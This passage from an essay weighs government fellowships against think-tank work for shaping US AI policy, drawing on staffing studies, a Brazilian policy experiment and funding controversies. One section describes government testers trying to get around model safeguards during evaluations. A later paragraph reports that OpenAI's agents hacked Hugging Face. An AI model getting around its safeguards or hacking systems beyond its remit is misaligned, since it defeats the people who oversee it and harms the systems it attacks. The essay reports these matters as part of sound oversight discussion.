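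In 2013–14, the longest-serving legislative aide in an average office had seven years of experience, far more than a new fellow. The study didn't measure whether technical knowledge could make up for the difference.

Montgomery and Nyhan studied members of Congress who had employed the same aide. If staff take their skills and opinions with them, these members should resemble each other more than their party, seniority and other characteristics would predict. Using data from 1997 to 2010, the researchers found a small effect for senior aides such as chiefs of staff. When the average effectiveness score of the colleagues linked to a member through shared senior aides was one point higher, the member's own predicted score was 0.043 points higher (95% interval about 0.01 to 0.10).

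Including policy aides made the effect on effectiveness too small to distinguish from zero. By contrast, senior aides alone made no clear difference to voting, but senior and policy aides together were associated with slightly more similar votes. This fits their jobs, since senior aides negotiate for the office while policy aides advise on individual votes.

Similar members might just hire similar people. To check, Montgomery and Nyhan looked at members who hadn't yet shared a senior aide but would later. If staff caused the similarity, it shouldn't appear before the aide moved. Across all years, the estimate for these future links was 0.027, which wasn't clearly different from either zero or the 0.043 for real links. In the Congress that began in 2003, which had the strongest result for real links, the estimate was 0.193 for real links and 0.215 for future ones. So at least in that Congress,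 the similarity may have had little to do with the aides. The researchers advise caution about interpreting their results as causal.

Kao and Ji's design supports a stronger causal claim. They used House payroll records from 2016 to 2022 covering about 15,000 staff, of whom roughly 2,800 moved between offices. By tracking offices' output as people came and went, they estimated that staff accounted for about 40% of the difference in bill production between high- and low-output offices, with a range of 37% to 49% across methods. The share fell to 20–25% for bills that left committee or passed the House, outcomes over which personal staff have less control.

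An office's output changed in the quarter an aide arrived, with no sign of a trend beforehand, and the effect disappeared in the quarter the aide left. This makes it less likely that productive offices were simply attracting people who were already improving. But a member could still hire an aide just after deciding to introduce more bills. Kao and Ji tried to correct for this with another method and got a higher figure, 85.5%, but it was too imprecise to rely on.

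The immediate effect suggests that people can contribute even in a short placement. However, the aides who moved had already worked for another House member, and their House careers averaged nearly four years. An engineer with no experience of Congress would probably take longer to become useful. The measure also counts bills that an office cosponsored from the start as well as those it wrote, so an office could raise its total without drafting anything.

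Kao and Ji also found that aides in the same office were close substitutes, and that good aides achieved more with effective members. This is a reason to place a fellow with a member who is good at passing laws but has nobody to work on AI. The typical aide had almost no effect on the number of bills, largely because most House staff don't work on legislation, but a few had as much effect as a member of Congress.

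Until 1995, groups of House members called legislative service organisations could use official House resources to employ shared staff. LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* reports that the members who led these groups became less effective lawmakers after the House banned the arrangement. Because the ban was sudden and covered every group, the decline is harder to attribute to members' own hiring decisions. The analysis also accounted for party standing and positions of influence, which matters because Republicans had just taken control of the House. However, losing an established team is a much bigger change than losing one fellow.

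These findings make it plausible that a good fellow can change what an office does within a year, but they don't measure how much. They are even less useful for estimating influence in agencies and the White House, which rarely publish who wrote which clause.

### Testing AI models as a government job

Researchers and engineers at the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart also work inside government, but they mainly test AI models, and many never draft a law or rule. The British institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It hires technical specialists directly, so an engineer doesn't need a policy fellowship to work there.

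A tester might want to know whether a model can help someone break into a computer network. They design a set of tasks, get access to the model from its developer and run it many times. They may also try to get around the safeguards meant to make it refuse. The team then reports its findings to the developer and officials. A fairly junior researcher can make important decisions about how to design the test and interpret the results, but somebody else decides whether to release the model.

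Testing methods are still developing, especially for agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of actions on their own. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said in HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* that earlier tests checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked a flight. These tests could miss mistakes the agent made along the way. There is no standard government process for testing how safely agents behave in the real world, so a researcher who develops a good one could affect many later tests.

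The American body, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name changed after a September 2026 executive order required agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Executive Gov's *Beth Puchek Named CPSC Chief AI Officer*. CAISSI remains part of NIST and has a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before deployment.

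CAISI's leadership has been unstable. The government hired a director in April 2026 and removed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST director Arvind Raman became acting head, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). By November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

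The centre is also small. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, according to *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë*, an Albanian summary of the Associated Press's reporting. OpenAI, whose models the centre may have to test, has called for it to receive more money and support.

Officials recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, and the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the changes to coordination problems with the Department of Commerce. Critics worry that political appointees could change or suppress findings that embarrass the administration or AI companies. Supporters think that being closer to the president could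 give the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

Both could be right. A tester who finds a serious problem might now reach a senior decision-maker within days, but if the decision-maker ignores the finding and the centre doesn't publish it, Congress and the public may never hear about it. Someone considering a job there should ask who receives the test results, who can change them and whether the centre expects to resume publishing.

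## How people placed in think tanks influence AI policy

Like fellows in government, think-tank staff depend on informal power, but they work outside the office that makes the decision. A think-tank researcher might write a proposal that a senator's staff later turn into a bill, or find a mistake in a draft rule after an agency has published it. Suppose the researcher, like the government fellow in the previous section, thinks companies should have to report serious security incidents caused by their frontier models to the government.

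### What think-tank staff do

A think-tank researcher can work out a policy in detail before any official needs it. For example, a researcher can spend three months defining a serious AI incident by reading the reporting rules for aviation and cybersecurity, interviewing security staff at AI companies and comparing several definitions. A congressional aide who covers a dozen subjects doesn't have that time. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, did this kind of early work on AI chips. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* describes how CSET began studying export controls in 2019, when few policymakers were thinking about AI. CSET had already done the research when AI progress sped up and officials wanted advice.

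The researcher then has to get the proposal to people who can use it. According to 80,000 Hours, the most effective think tanks build trust with staff and officials instead of relying on someone to read a 50-page report. Much of this happens in private briefings, often with a short memo. An office that trusts the researcher may also share a draft bill and ask for comments. The researcher might notice that the draft covers only models a company sells and misses a more capable one that the company uses internally. Most US think tanks are charities, which may do only limited lobbying, so some have a sister organisation for it.

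Congressional committees also invite outside experts to testify. CSET researchers testified on how useful controls on AI hardware might be. Testimony puts an argument on the public record, where staff in other offices can find and quote it. However, committees often choose witnesses who support what the chair already wants, so an invitation doesn't show that the testimony changed anyone's mind.

Op-eds, interviews and reports can make a policy option respectable. A senator may not want to be the first to propose mandatory incident reporting, but may support it once former officials from both parties have defended it in print. A proposal that Congress rejects can still make policymakers take the next version more seriously. This kind of influence is very hard to trace to one article.

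Think tanks also bring together people who might not otherwise meet, which Washington calls convening. The researcher could invite Senate staff, Commerce Department officials and engineers from several AI companies to a private meeting to discuss what a company could realistically report within three days of an incident. The engineers might explain that they rarely know the cause by then, which would be a good reason to require a short first report and a fuller one later. It's easier to make that change before the rule takes effect than after.

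Finally, think tanks train people who later enter government. CSET's founding director went on to advise the president on technology and national security. New administrations have thousands of political posts to fill and often recruit from think tanks that share their views. By January 2018, at least 66 current and former employees of the Heritage Foundation had joined the first Trump administration. Junior researchers sometimes follow a boss into government, so our researcher could later help write the reporting rule they proposed.

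### One idea from question to law

Philanthropy Roundtable's *Investing in Ideas Influencing Policy* (2023), a guide for donors, describes a sequence of stages, from choosing a question to promoting the findings, acting when a policy window opens, and working with allies. The incident-reporting idea could fail at any of these stages.

The researcher starts by choosing a question that an official could act on, such as which companies should report which AI incidents, to whom, and how soon. The broader question of whether AI incidents are becoming more common might suit an academic better. The project can fail at this point if no agency has the authority to collect the reports and Congress has no interest in granting it.

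After several months, the researcher completes a paper recommending that developers of frontier models send the Department of Commerce a first incident report within three days. The paper includes a definition, a cost estimate and sample legal text. If the researcher only urged the government to "improve incident reporting", nearly all the work would be left to an aide.

The researcher then briefs congressional offices and the department. Most ideas probably fail at this stage, although there don't seem to be good counts of how many fail at each one. An aide may agree with the paper and still do nothing, because the member cares more about something else or has no bill to add the proposal to. The researcher can't put the subject on the agenda, so the paper may go unused for years.

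A serious incident could open a policy window with little time for new research. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A think-tank researcher who had already written a relevant paper would need to update it and get it to the right aide within days. If the researcher's fellowship had ended, a colleague would have to do this and might not know the subject well enough.

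The proposal will also need allies. Insurers might want better data on AI incidents, and a company that already discloses its own incidents might want competitors to do the same. Philanthropy Roundtable notes that coalitions of nonprofits often contributed to the successes it attributes to think tanks. Allies make adoption more likely, but they make it harder to work out how much difference the researcher made.

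If an office adopts the idea, the bill still has to get through committee, be attached to a must-pass bill and survive the final negotiations. Opponents may weaken the definition until it covers almost nothing. Unlike a Senate fellow, the researcher can also take the same paper to a state. California included safety incident reporting in SB 53, the law on frontier AI companies that its governor signed in September 2025.

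If ideas had a 50% chance of surviving each of these six stages, one in 64 would become law. The real chances are unknown and differ from one stage to the next, but even good research can easily have no effect when it has to get through so many stages.

### Advantages and limits of working outside government

Besides time, the main advantage of working at a think tank is freedom. A researcher who thinks incident reporting matters more than chip exports can propose to work on it, while a congressional aide has to work on whatever the member needs. The researcher can also criticise the government in public. If federal officials refused to publish the results of a worrying model test, the researcher could write an article saying so, which an agency employee usually couldn't do.

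A researcher can also work with several offices at once. Congressional aides almost always work for one party and rarely switch later, but someone at a nonpartisan think tank can brief both Republican and Democratic offices, as well as the agency that would run the programme. Researchers at think tanks closely tied to one party can do this less easily, although they may have excellent access when that party is in power.

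Citizenship can limit which placements are open to a candidate. Only US citizens can get a security clearance, which most White House jobs and many agency jobs require. A think tank can usually hire anyone who is allowed to work in the United States, so it may be the only policy placement open to a foreign engineer.

Think-tank researchers are at a disadvantage because they have no formal power. If the Department of Commerce ignores a researcher's paper, the researcher can only try again or try someone else. Researchers also have less information than officials. The department may know about confidential incidents that would change the proposal, or may have rejected a similar idea for a legal reason it never published. Researchers don't control the timing either. An aide may need comments by the next morning, when the researcher is travelling or busy with a report for a funder.

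Junior researchers seldom have all of a think tank's advantages. Senior staff and funders often choose the topic, and a supervisor may already know what they want the report to conclude. Entry-level jobs can include booking travel, tracking budgets and organising events, and some assistants write articles that appear under a senior colleague's name. Officials are also more likely to take a call from a former deputy secretary than from a recent graduate. The first term for Horizon's junior fellows lasts only six months, which is enough time to contribute to a paper but often not enough to develop a proposal, publish it and persuade an office to use it. They may have more effect by joining a project that an experienced colleague has already started.

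### An experiment with Brazilian mayors

Some of the best evidence that research can change decisions comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,818 mayors who attended a convention in 2016. The researchers randomly chose 881 to invite to a 45-minute session about sending reminder letters to taxpayers, and did not invite the other 937. At the session, a presenter handed out a short policy brief and described studies showing that the letters made people more likely to pay.

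Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent reminders. The interviewers didn't know which mayors had been invited. They reached at least one official in 81% of municipalities, with no significant difference between the groups.

Of the invited mayors, 37.9% attended the session. Attending made a municipality 10.3 percentage points more likely to use reminders, which 31.7% of the control group used. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from about zero to 21 points. The session probably worked, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Averaged over all invited mayors, whether or not they attended, the effect was about 4 points.

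The session had no detectable effect on electronic procurement or on financial incentives for taxpayers. This makes it less likely that the invited mayors had become keener on reform in general or gave answers to please the interviewer. Tax officials in their municipalities also gave more accurate estimates of how well the letters worked, which suggests the mayors passed the information on. But Hjort and colleagues accept that the session may have worked by telling mayors the policy existed, or that a recommendation with no research behind it might have worked equally well.

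In a second experiment, 764 municipal officials could give up part of their stake in a prize draw to learn the results of studies on early childhood programmes. They gave up the equivalent of about $36 on average, and generally moved their beliefs towards what the studies found. Larger studies influenced them more, though not by as much as they should have according to a simple statistical model. About a quarter of the officials didn't change their beliefs.

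These results are encouraging for think tanks because they suggest that some officials want research and will act on it if someone brings it to them. But AI policy is a much harder case. Reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial, and a mayor can introduce them without asking a legislature. An incident-reporting law would impose costs on powerful companies and need many people to agree. The mayors also heard about the letters from an association they trusted, working with well-known universities, and Hjort and colleagues note that officials may respond differently to a think tank.

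The experiment also doesn't measure the effect of one extra researcher. It tested the effect of communicating existing findings, since other people had already done the studies on reminder letters. An extra researcher at a think tank may produce new findings, communicate existing ones better, or write a paper that another institute would have published anyway.

The effect of a briefing also depends on how many people in the audience can act on their own. About 334 invited mayors attended, so the central estimate implies that roughly 34 more municipalities adopted the letters, although the true number could be close to zero or twice as high. That is a lot of policy change for a short talk given several times, and it was possible because each mayor could decide separately. An AI researcher in Washington usually has to influence one federal decision, and persuading 10% of the people involved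 may achieve nothing. Briefing officials in many different states would be more like the Brazilian case.

### How the two parties use research

Alexander Furnas, a political scientist at Northwestern University, says think tanks have an "extremely profound influence" in the US (*Northwestern Study Finds Science Used Differently by Policymakers in Different Parties*, Northwestern University, 2025). His data show what think tanks and congressional committees cite, but they can't show how large that influence is.

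*Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, by Furnas, LaPira and Wang, examined 49,345 documents from congressional committees and 191,118 from 121 think tanks with a clear political leaning. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled ones. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as those from right-leaning ones.

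Committees might differ for reasons unrelated to party, such as their subject, so the researchers looked at how the same committee changed when control passed to the other party. After a switch from Republicans to Democrats, a committee cited science an average of 196 more times in the next two-year Congress.

The two parties also cited different research. Only 5–6% of the cited papers appeared in documents from both sides, compared with the 12–13% expected if party had made no difference. In one pair of reports on the minimum wage, a left-leaning think tank cited several papers on who gains and loses from an increase, while a right-leaning one cited almost only papers on job losses. Of the 62 papers cited in the two reports, one appeared in both.

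Evidence that persuades one office may not persuade the next, which makes it harder for a researcher to brief both parties. Differences in trust in scientists may be part of the reason. In a survey of about 3,500 people who work in or around government, 96.0% of Democrats and 63.7% of Republicans at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge. In some Republican offices, a researcher might do better to start with a security engineer's account of an actual incident than with an academic paper.

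Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, found that papers cited by both sides made up 6.7% of the total, compared with 14.1% expected by chance. The shortfall was especially large in computer science, where the rate was only 20–25% of that expected. This is discouraging for AI policy, though the study covers much more than AI.

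Think-tank documents that cited at least one of these shared papers received 36.9% more citations from other policy documents, after adjusting for differences such as topic, year and think tank. The difference was 65.0% for right-leaning think tanks and 25.6% for left-leaning ones. Furnas and Wang say their results don't establish that citing research both parties accept makes a report more influential. The difference could also arise because careful authors both find the best papers and write better reports.

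Both studies leave out centrist and nonpartisan think tanks, so the results may not apply to many of the institutes that work on AI. More importantly, citations are an unreliable measure of influence on decisions. A committee may choose a policy first and look for supporting papers afterwards. An extra researcher could be cited dozens of times without changing any votes, or could get a clause changed in a private meeting and never be cited for it.

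### Rare but large successes

The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a Washington think tank, is a good example of success outside AI. It works on federal and state budgets and on programmes for people with low incomes, such as WIC, which provides food to women, infants and young children. CBPP helped develop and then campaigned for a proposal to make infant formula manufacturers compete for WIC contracts. Under this system, a state gives its contract to the company that offers the lowest price after a rebate.

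CBPP's *WIC’s Competitive Bidding Process for Infant Formula Is Highly Cost-Effective* describes how two formula companies sharply reduced the savings from competitive bidding when all states had to introduce it. Ross Laboratories lowered the discounts it offered. Mead Johnson then publicly announced the largest discount it would offer in its supposedly sealed bids, at about the same level as Ross's. A Senate subcommittee held hearings, the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation and 19 state attorneys general sued the companies. A think tank could publicise the problem, but only government bodies could summon the companies or take them to court.

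Open Philanthropy's review of CBPP cites an official estimate that competitive bidding saves $1.8 billion a year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, later found in *WIC Infant Formula* (2025) that the contracts reduce WIC's costs and modestly raise retail prices. This is independent evidence that the policy saves the programme money, but it doesn't show how much credit CBPP deserves, because officials or another organisation might eventually have proposed the same thing. Still, even a small share of the credit would make CBPP's work worthwhile. At $1.8 billion a year, introducing the policy one month earlier would save about $150 million.

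The Center for Global Development claims a success of similar size. It promoted advance market commitments, in which donors promise to buy a vaccine at an agreed price if a company supplies it. *Building a Think and Do Tank*, an article by the center's staff in Stanford Social Innovation Review, says they helped turn this academic idea into a $1.5 billion programme that prevented millions of childhood deaths. The staff are describing their own work, so the claim needs more checking than GAO's finding. The article also admits that many think tanks fall short.

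Other people who know think tanks well are more sceptical. On Think Tanks' *Not influential but useful* (2024) argues that think tanks have less influence than they claim, and that their critics exaggerate it too. A critic who blames a think tank for a bad law also makes the think tank look more powerful. Andrew Selee interviewed many people in the field for his book *What Should Think Tanks Do?* (2013). The publisher's description of the book says that how think tanks achieve and measure impact is still "fuzzy and underexplored".

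Selee's view is compatible with the success stories. CBPP and the Center for Global Development are well known partly because they succeeded, and few institutes publish lists of their unused reports. Nobody has counted enough projects to say how rare successes are, and the rate probably varies a lot between institutes.

There is even less of a record in AI. Several experts told 80,000 Hours that a lot of AI governance research may prove useless. Results can take years to appear, and if the government adopts a policy, it's usually hard to tell whether a particular paper led to it or whether the policy was good. CSET had useful research ready when officials became interested in chips, but other researchers who started early may have chosen subjects that never became important.

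## The argument that government placements have more impact

The argument for preferring government placements has four premises:

1. People with formal power make the decisions that matter most for frontier AI, and a government placement puts someone close to them.
2. AI expertise is scarcer in government than in think tanks, so one more expert adds more there.
3. The effect of a government placement lasts.
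4. The placed person serves the host office and the public, not whoever pays their salary.

The conclusion is that one more government placement does more to improve AI policy than one more think-tank placement.

The premises cover most of the impact formula: how much a person changes a decision, how much better they are than a replacement, how long the change lasts, and whether it is an improvement. They leave out how many decisions each person influences, which is often the think-tank researcher's main advantage. So someone could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion, because researchers may influence enough decisions to make up for having less effect on each.

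### Closeness to the people who decide

Only people with formal power can turn a proposal into law. A think-tank researcher can write a bill, but only a member of Congress can introduce it. At the end of June 2026, Nathaniel Moran, a Republican House member from Texas, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require frontier AI companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. About a month later, OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, Moran's bill was the only one that would have forced OpenAI to disclose the attack.

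However, working for a member of Congress doesn't always put someone close to a decision. Moran isn't on the committees that handle most major AI legislation. He sits on the House's select committee on China, which has technology specialists on its staff but can't send bills to the floor. An aide in his office could help write an excellent bill and then have to persuade other members' staff to act on it, much as a think-tank researcher would.

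Most AI bills don't get far. Members of Congress introduced about 150 of them between January 2025 and the spring of 2026, but legislation was still "elusive", according to *Congressional Investigations Quarterly Q1 2026* (2026), a review by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An aide who worked on one of these bills was close to the decision, but Congress probably never made one.

Agency jobs can be just as far from policy decisions. CAISI, the Department of Commerce's AI testing centre, assesses models' cybersecurity risks. In July 2026, the White House launched Gold Eagle, an AI cybersecurity programme that coordinates vulnerability reports across agencies. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that Commerce was named as a participant but CAISI was not. An engineer at CAISI could therefore be working on AI cybersecurity for the government while the centre had no official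 part in the programme.

People outside government can sometimes influence what several congressional offices propose before any of them has a draft. Samuel Hammond directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank that runs the Conservative AI Policy Fellowship. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, he says that congressional staff increasingly come to him because their boss wants to "do something on AI" and has given them no other direction.

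Reaching many offices is most valuable when each can act alone, as the Brazilian mayors could. State legislators are a large audience of this kind, and they introduced 1,346 AI bills across 48 states in 2026.

But Hammond runs a team and has a reputation. A new think-tank fellow can't expect congressional staff to call them, and may not know what a congressional office can use. Lars Erik Schonander briefed congressional staff while at the same think tank, before his TechCongress fellowship. He told Roll Call that it felt odd to recommend policy without having worked on Capitol Hill.

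For someone without a reputation, working for a decision-maker is probably the quicker way to affect a decision, as long as that person is going to make one. So the premise is much more convincing for an aide to a committee chair than for government jobs in general.

### The shortage of AI expertise

In October 2026, Irwin reported that no House member appeared to employ a personal staffer who worked only on AI. Moran was about to become the first by hiring an AI fellow for the Congress that begins in January 2027. Every other office, he said, has someone who handles AI questions as one of several subjects.

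The finding covers only people whom House members hire directly for their own offices, so it leaves out senators' staff, committee staff and fellows paid by an outside organization. Committees supply much of the House's technical knowledge through briefings, which personal staff then adapt to their member's priorities.

Fellowships fill only a small part of the gap. TechCongress (2026) announced 16 fellows in January, about one for every 33 members of Congress, and some work on subjects other than AI.

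Congress used to have its own technology experts. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment to study complex technologies and advise legislators. Committee heads requested the studies, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. The office produced about 750 reports in 23 years. Congress closed it in the 1990s, during Newt Gingrich's push for smaller government. By then it cost $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money.

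The Government Accountability Office took on part of this work in 2019, when it set up a science and technology team. The team has since grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that it was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. The team covers all of science and technology, so the more than 50 added staff aren't necessarily AI specialists.

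Zach Graves, a colleague of Hammond's, thinks a modern version of the old office would cost closer to $100 million a year. At Horizon's 2027 rates, that would pay for more than 600 fellows, not counting training and administration. The fellows would do a different job from the old office, which could spend months on a report for a bipartisan board. A fellow can tell one senator by the next morning whether an amendment makes technical sense.

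The best reason to think that an extra expert in Congress would make a difference is that many offices have no experts of their own and learn about AI from company-sponsored briefings. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google $16.5 million, though not all of it concerned AI. OpenAI and Anthropic spent $6 million between them. Hammond points out that Nvidia has plenty of chip experts but also makes money from the chip sales that Congress may restrict. If an office's next-best source on chip exports is Nvidia, even an average independent engineer could improve its decisions a lot.

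There is less evidence that think tanks already have enough experts, which is the other half of the premise. Nobody seems to have compared the number of AI specialists in think tanks with the number in government. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that several well-funded think tanks working on AI opened in Washington in 2023, so the supply of experts outside government has probably grown. But Hammond says that technical talent is scarce overall, "especially on the right". A conservative engineer might therefore be as hard to replace at a right-leaning think tank as in a Republican office.

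The shortage also varies between countries. Germany kept its equivalent of the Office of Technology Assessment, and its parliament had a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT came out. The UK exempted its AI Security Institute from the usual civil service pay limits so it could compete for technical staff. One more expert will probably add less in a place that already recruits them well.

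A more serious objection is that a scarce expert may be assigned to other work. Victoria Houed hoped to work on consumer protection when she applied to TechCongress. She ended up in the Speaker's office, where she remembers working on a bill to expand broadband and the antitrust report mentioned earlier. That work was useful, but her experience suggests that a fellow hired for AI could easily spend much of the year on something else. An aide who spends a quarter of their time on AI would need to have four times as much effect per hour of that work as a full-time researcher to achieve the same result.

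Some offices also lack an AI expert because the member doesn't want one. A new engineer there may write careful memos that nobody uses. Officials may not use the federal testing centre's assessments either, but outsiders can't tell because the centre stopped publishing them. Congress began asking for an explanation in August, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

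Horizon's matching process partly addresses this objection, because an office has to choose a fellow and fellows can turn offices down. But a fellow costs the office nothing, so accepting one is only weak evidence that it wants advice on AI. Moran's decision to use his own staff budget is better evidence. Free fellows might make it easier for Congress to avoid hiring its own experts, although there's no direct evidence of this. Kosar thinks the fellowships are broadly positive, especially when people stay in government, but asks why Congress doesn't hire the experts itself.

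### Whether the effect lasts

Elections can quickly change the value of a congressional placement. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The majority party hires most committee experts, so many Republican specialists will lose their jobs or have less influence from January. A fellow who joined a Republican chair's staff in the summer of 2026 will spend roughly the second half of their year in the minority.

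A programme can reduce this risk by placing fellows with both parties. The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Placing fellows with both parties protects the programme better than it protects the individual fellow, who still works for only one party.

In 2025, the Trump administration made large cuts to the federal workforce. Agencies dismissed many probationary employees, who had usually been in their jobs for only a year or two and had weaker legal protection. Fellows who have just accepted a permanent agency job are in the same position. The best outcome for a placement programme is a fellow who stays in government, but that fellow may lose the job just after the fellowship ends.

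Senior people can also lose their jobs, whatever their technical ability. Collin Burns directed the testing centre for four days in April 2026 before losing the job over his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. He had worked at the company, which was in a dispute with the administration.

A later administration can cancel a regulation just as easily whether a think-tank researcher proposed it or an agency fellow wrote it, so the risk of reversal isn't a reason to prefer think tanks. Personnel changes are more of a problem for government placements, because a think-tank researcher usually keeps their job when the other party wins. In the earlier worked example, the staffer scored 0.5 and the researcher 0.4, so the two would tie if personnel changes removed a fifth of the staffer's effect and none of the researcher's.

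Supporters of government placements can reply that statutes usually outlast the people who wrote them. A president can revoke an executive order without Congress, but repealing a law normally takes both chambers and the president's signature. With 56 senators, Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 needed to end debate on most bills, and 11 short of the 67 needed to override a veto. This shortfall makes it hard for them to pass a new AI law without Republican votes, but it would also make an existing one hard to repeal.

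The Office of Technology Assessment shows that a statute doesn't guarantee the survival of the body it creates. Congress stopped funding the office but never repealed the 1972 law that established it. A new AI testing body created by statute could lose its funding in the same way. A law that requires companies to report incidents should be more durable, because the companies' duty remains even if an agency's budget shrinks, although enforcement may get worse.

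The careers of people trained in government can also outlast an administration. After her year in Congress, Houed went to the Department of Commerce to work on AI policy and strategy. She spent 2025 helping to start the Recoding America Fund, a nonprofit that aims to strengthen the US government. TechCongress founder Travis Moore says that two-thirds of the programme's alumni go into public service or nonprofits. Some of them might have done so anyway, but the Harvard study described earlier also found lasting effects on careers, which continued for years.

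Moore's figure counts nonprofits, and Houed now has experience in one. So some of the lasting value of a government placement comes after officials leave government and use what they learned elsewhere. Government placements probably have lasting effects, but it is much less clear that these effects last longer than those of think-tank placements, which the Harvard study didn't cover.

### Who the placed person serves

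*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarizes an October 2023 Politico investigation into Horizon and its main early funder, Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading the Senate's work on AI with majority leader Chuck Schumer each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, who had recently announced plans to license AI companies, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

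Several of Politico's sources thought the arrangement was a conflict of interest, since Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics also feared that fellows would make Congress focus on long-term risks from AI and neglect more immediate rules for technology companies.

These findings are good evidence of access, but they don't show that any fellow changed a decision, or did so for a funder's benefit. It's also unclear whether licensing would help the leading AI companies. A licence could keep smaller competitors out, but a rule that applied only to the most capable models would mostly burden the companies building them. Lazzaro calls the influence covert, which seems too strong for a fellowship that Open Philanthropy had advertised publicly. However, the House didn't require fellows to disclose who paid them, so the public couldn't easily find out which offices had these fellows.

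Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at the Project On Government Oversight, told the Washington Examiner that the AI industry was inserting its own people into Congress, where they might write laws about AI. He called this a conflict of interest. In his view, fellows shouldn't work on policies in which their funder has an interest.

Horizon's money comes largely from people who care about AI policy. Open Philanthropy gave it $2.9 million to start, and Good Ventures, a foundation run by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, gave $11.8 million in 2023. Stretton's description is still too simple, because a foundation with ties to AI companies isn't the same as the AI industry. But his objection applies even without an industry link, since a philanthropist can also want particular laws.

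Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for ideology, and leaves fellows' work entirely to their host offices. It also said its donors and fellows had views from across the political spectrum. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said Horizon was a separate organisation and denied that the foundation had a say in screening, training or placing fellows, according to The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*. He said Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to the foundation until they could set up their own legal entity and pay the fellows directly.

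If true, these replies answer the worry that donors tell fellows what to do, but they are less convincing about the influence donors have by choosing what to fund. A donor who pays for 20 fellows in AI and other emerging technologies, and none in housing, will probably get Congress to pay more attention to technology without ever speaking to a fellow. People who care a lot about AI risk may also be more likely to apply, even if nobody screens for that view. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that the fellows disagreed about export controls and effective altruism, but nobody has published a proper survey of their views.

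The case of Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, shows how hard it is to identify a fellow's influence. While hosting a Horizon fellow, his office worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's on letters about Nvidia's relationship with China. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones when buying advanced chips. Many supporters of Horizon's funders favour tighter controls on chip exports, but so do many national security conservatives. Banks may have wanted a technology fellow because he already planned to act on chips. His office didn't answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

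Offices without outside-funded fellows are also subject to outside influence. Moore (2026) reports in *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* that the Innovative Future Collective, whose members include lobbyists for OpenAI and other AI companies, has paid for House and Senate staff to visit San Francisco, Los Angeles and London. So the realistic alternative to a fellow is often an aide who hears mainly from companies, though this doesn't excuse a conflict of interest in a fellowship.

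The critics in Politico's reporting had worried that the fellowships were too friendly to the leading AI companies, but by September 2026 Trump administration officials were attacking effective altruism for hindering the industry. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and many of its supporters think advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, interprets the attacks as an attempt to discredit concern about AI before it leads to new laws.

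The press also returned to funding. *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026) covered accusations that groups linked to Moskovitz were running a coordinated campaign to shape AI policy. The funder was Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Two days later, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reported that allies of Anthropic were funding organisations that warned about AI.

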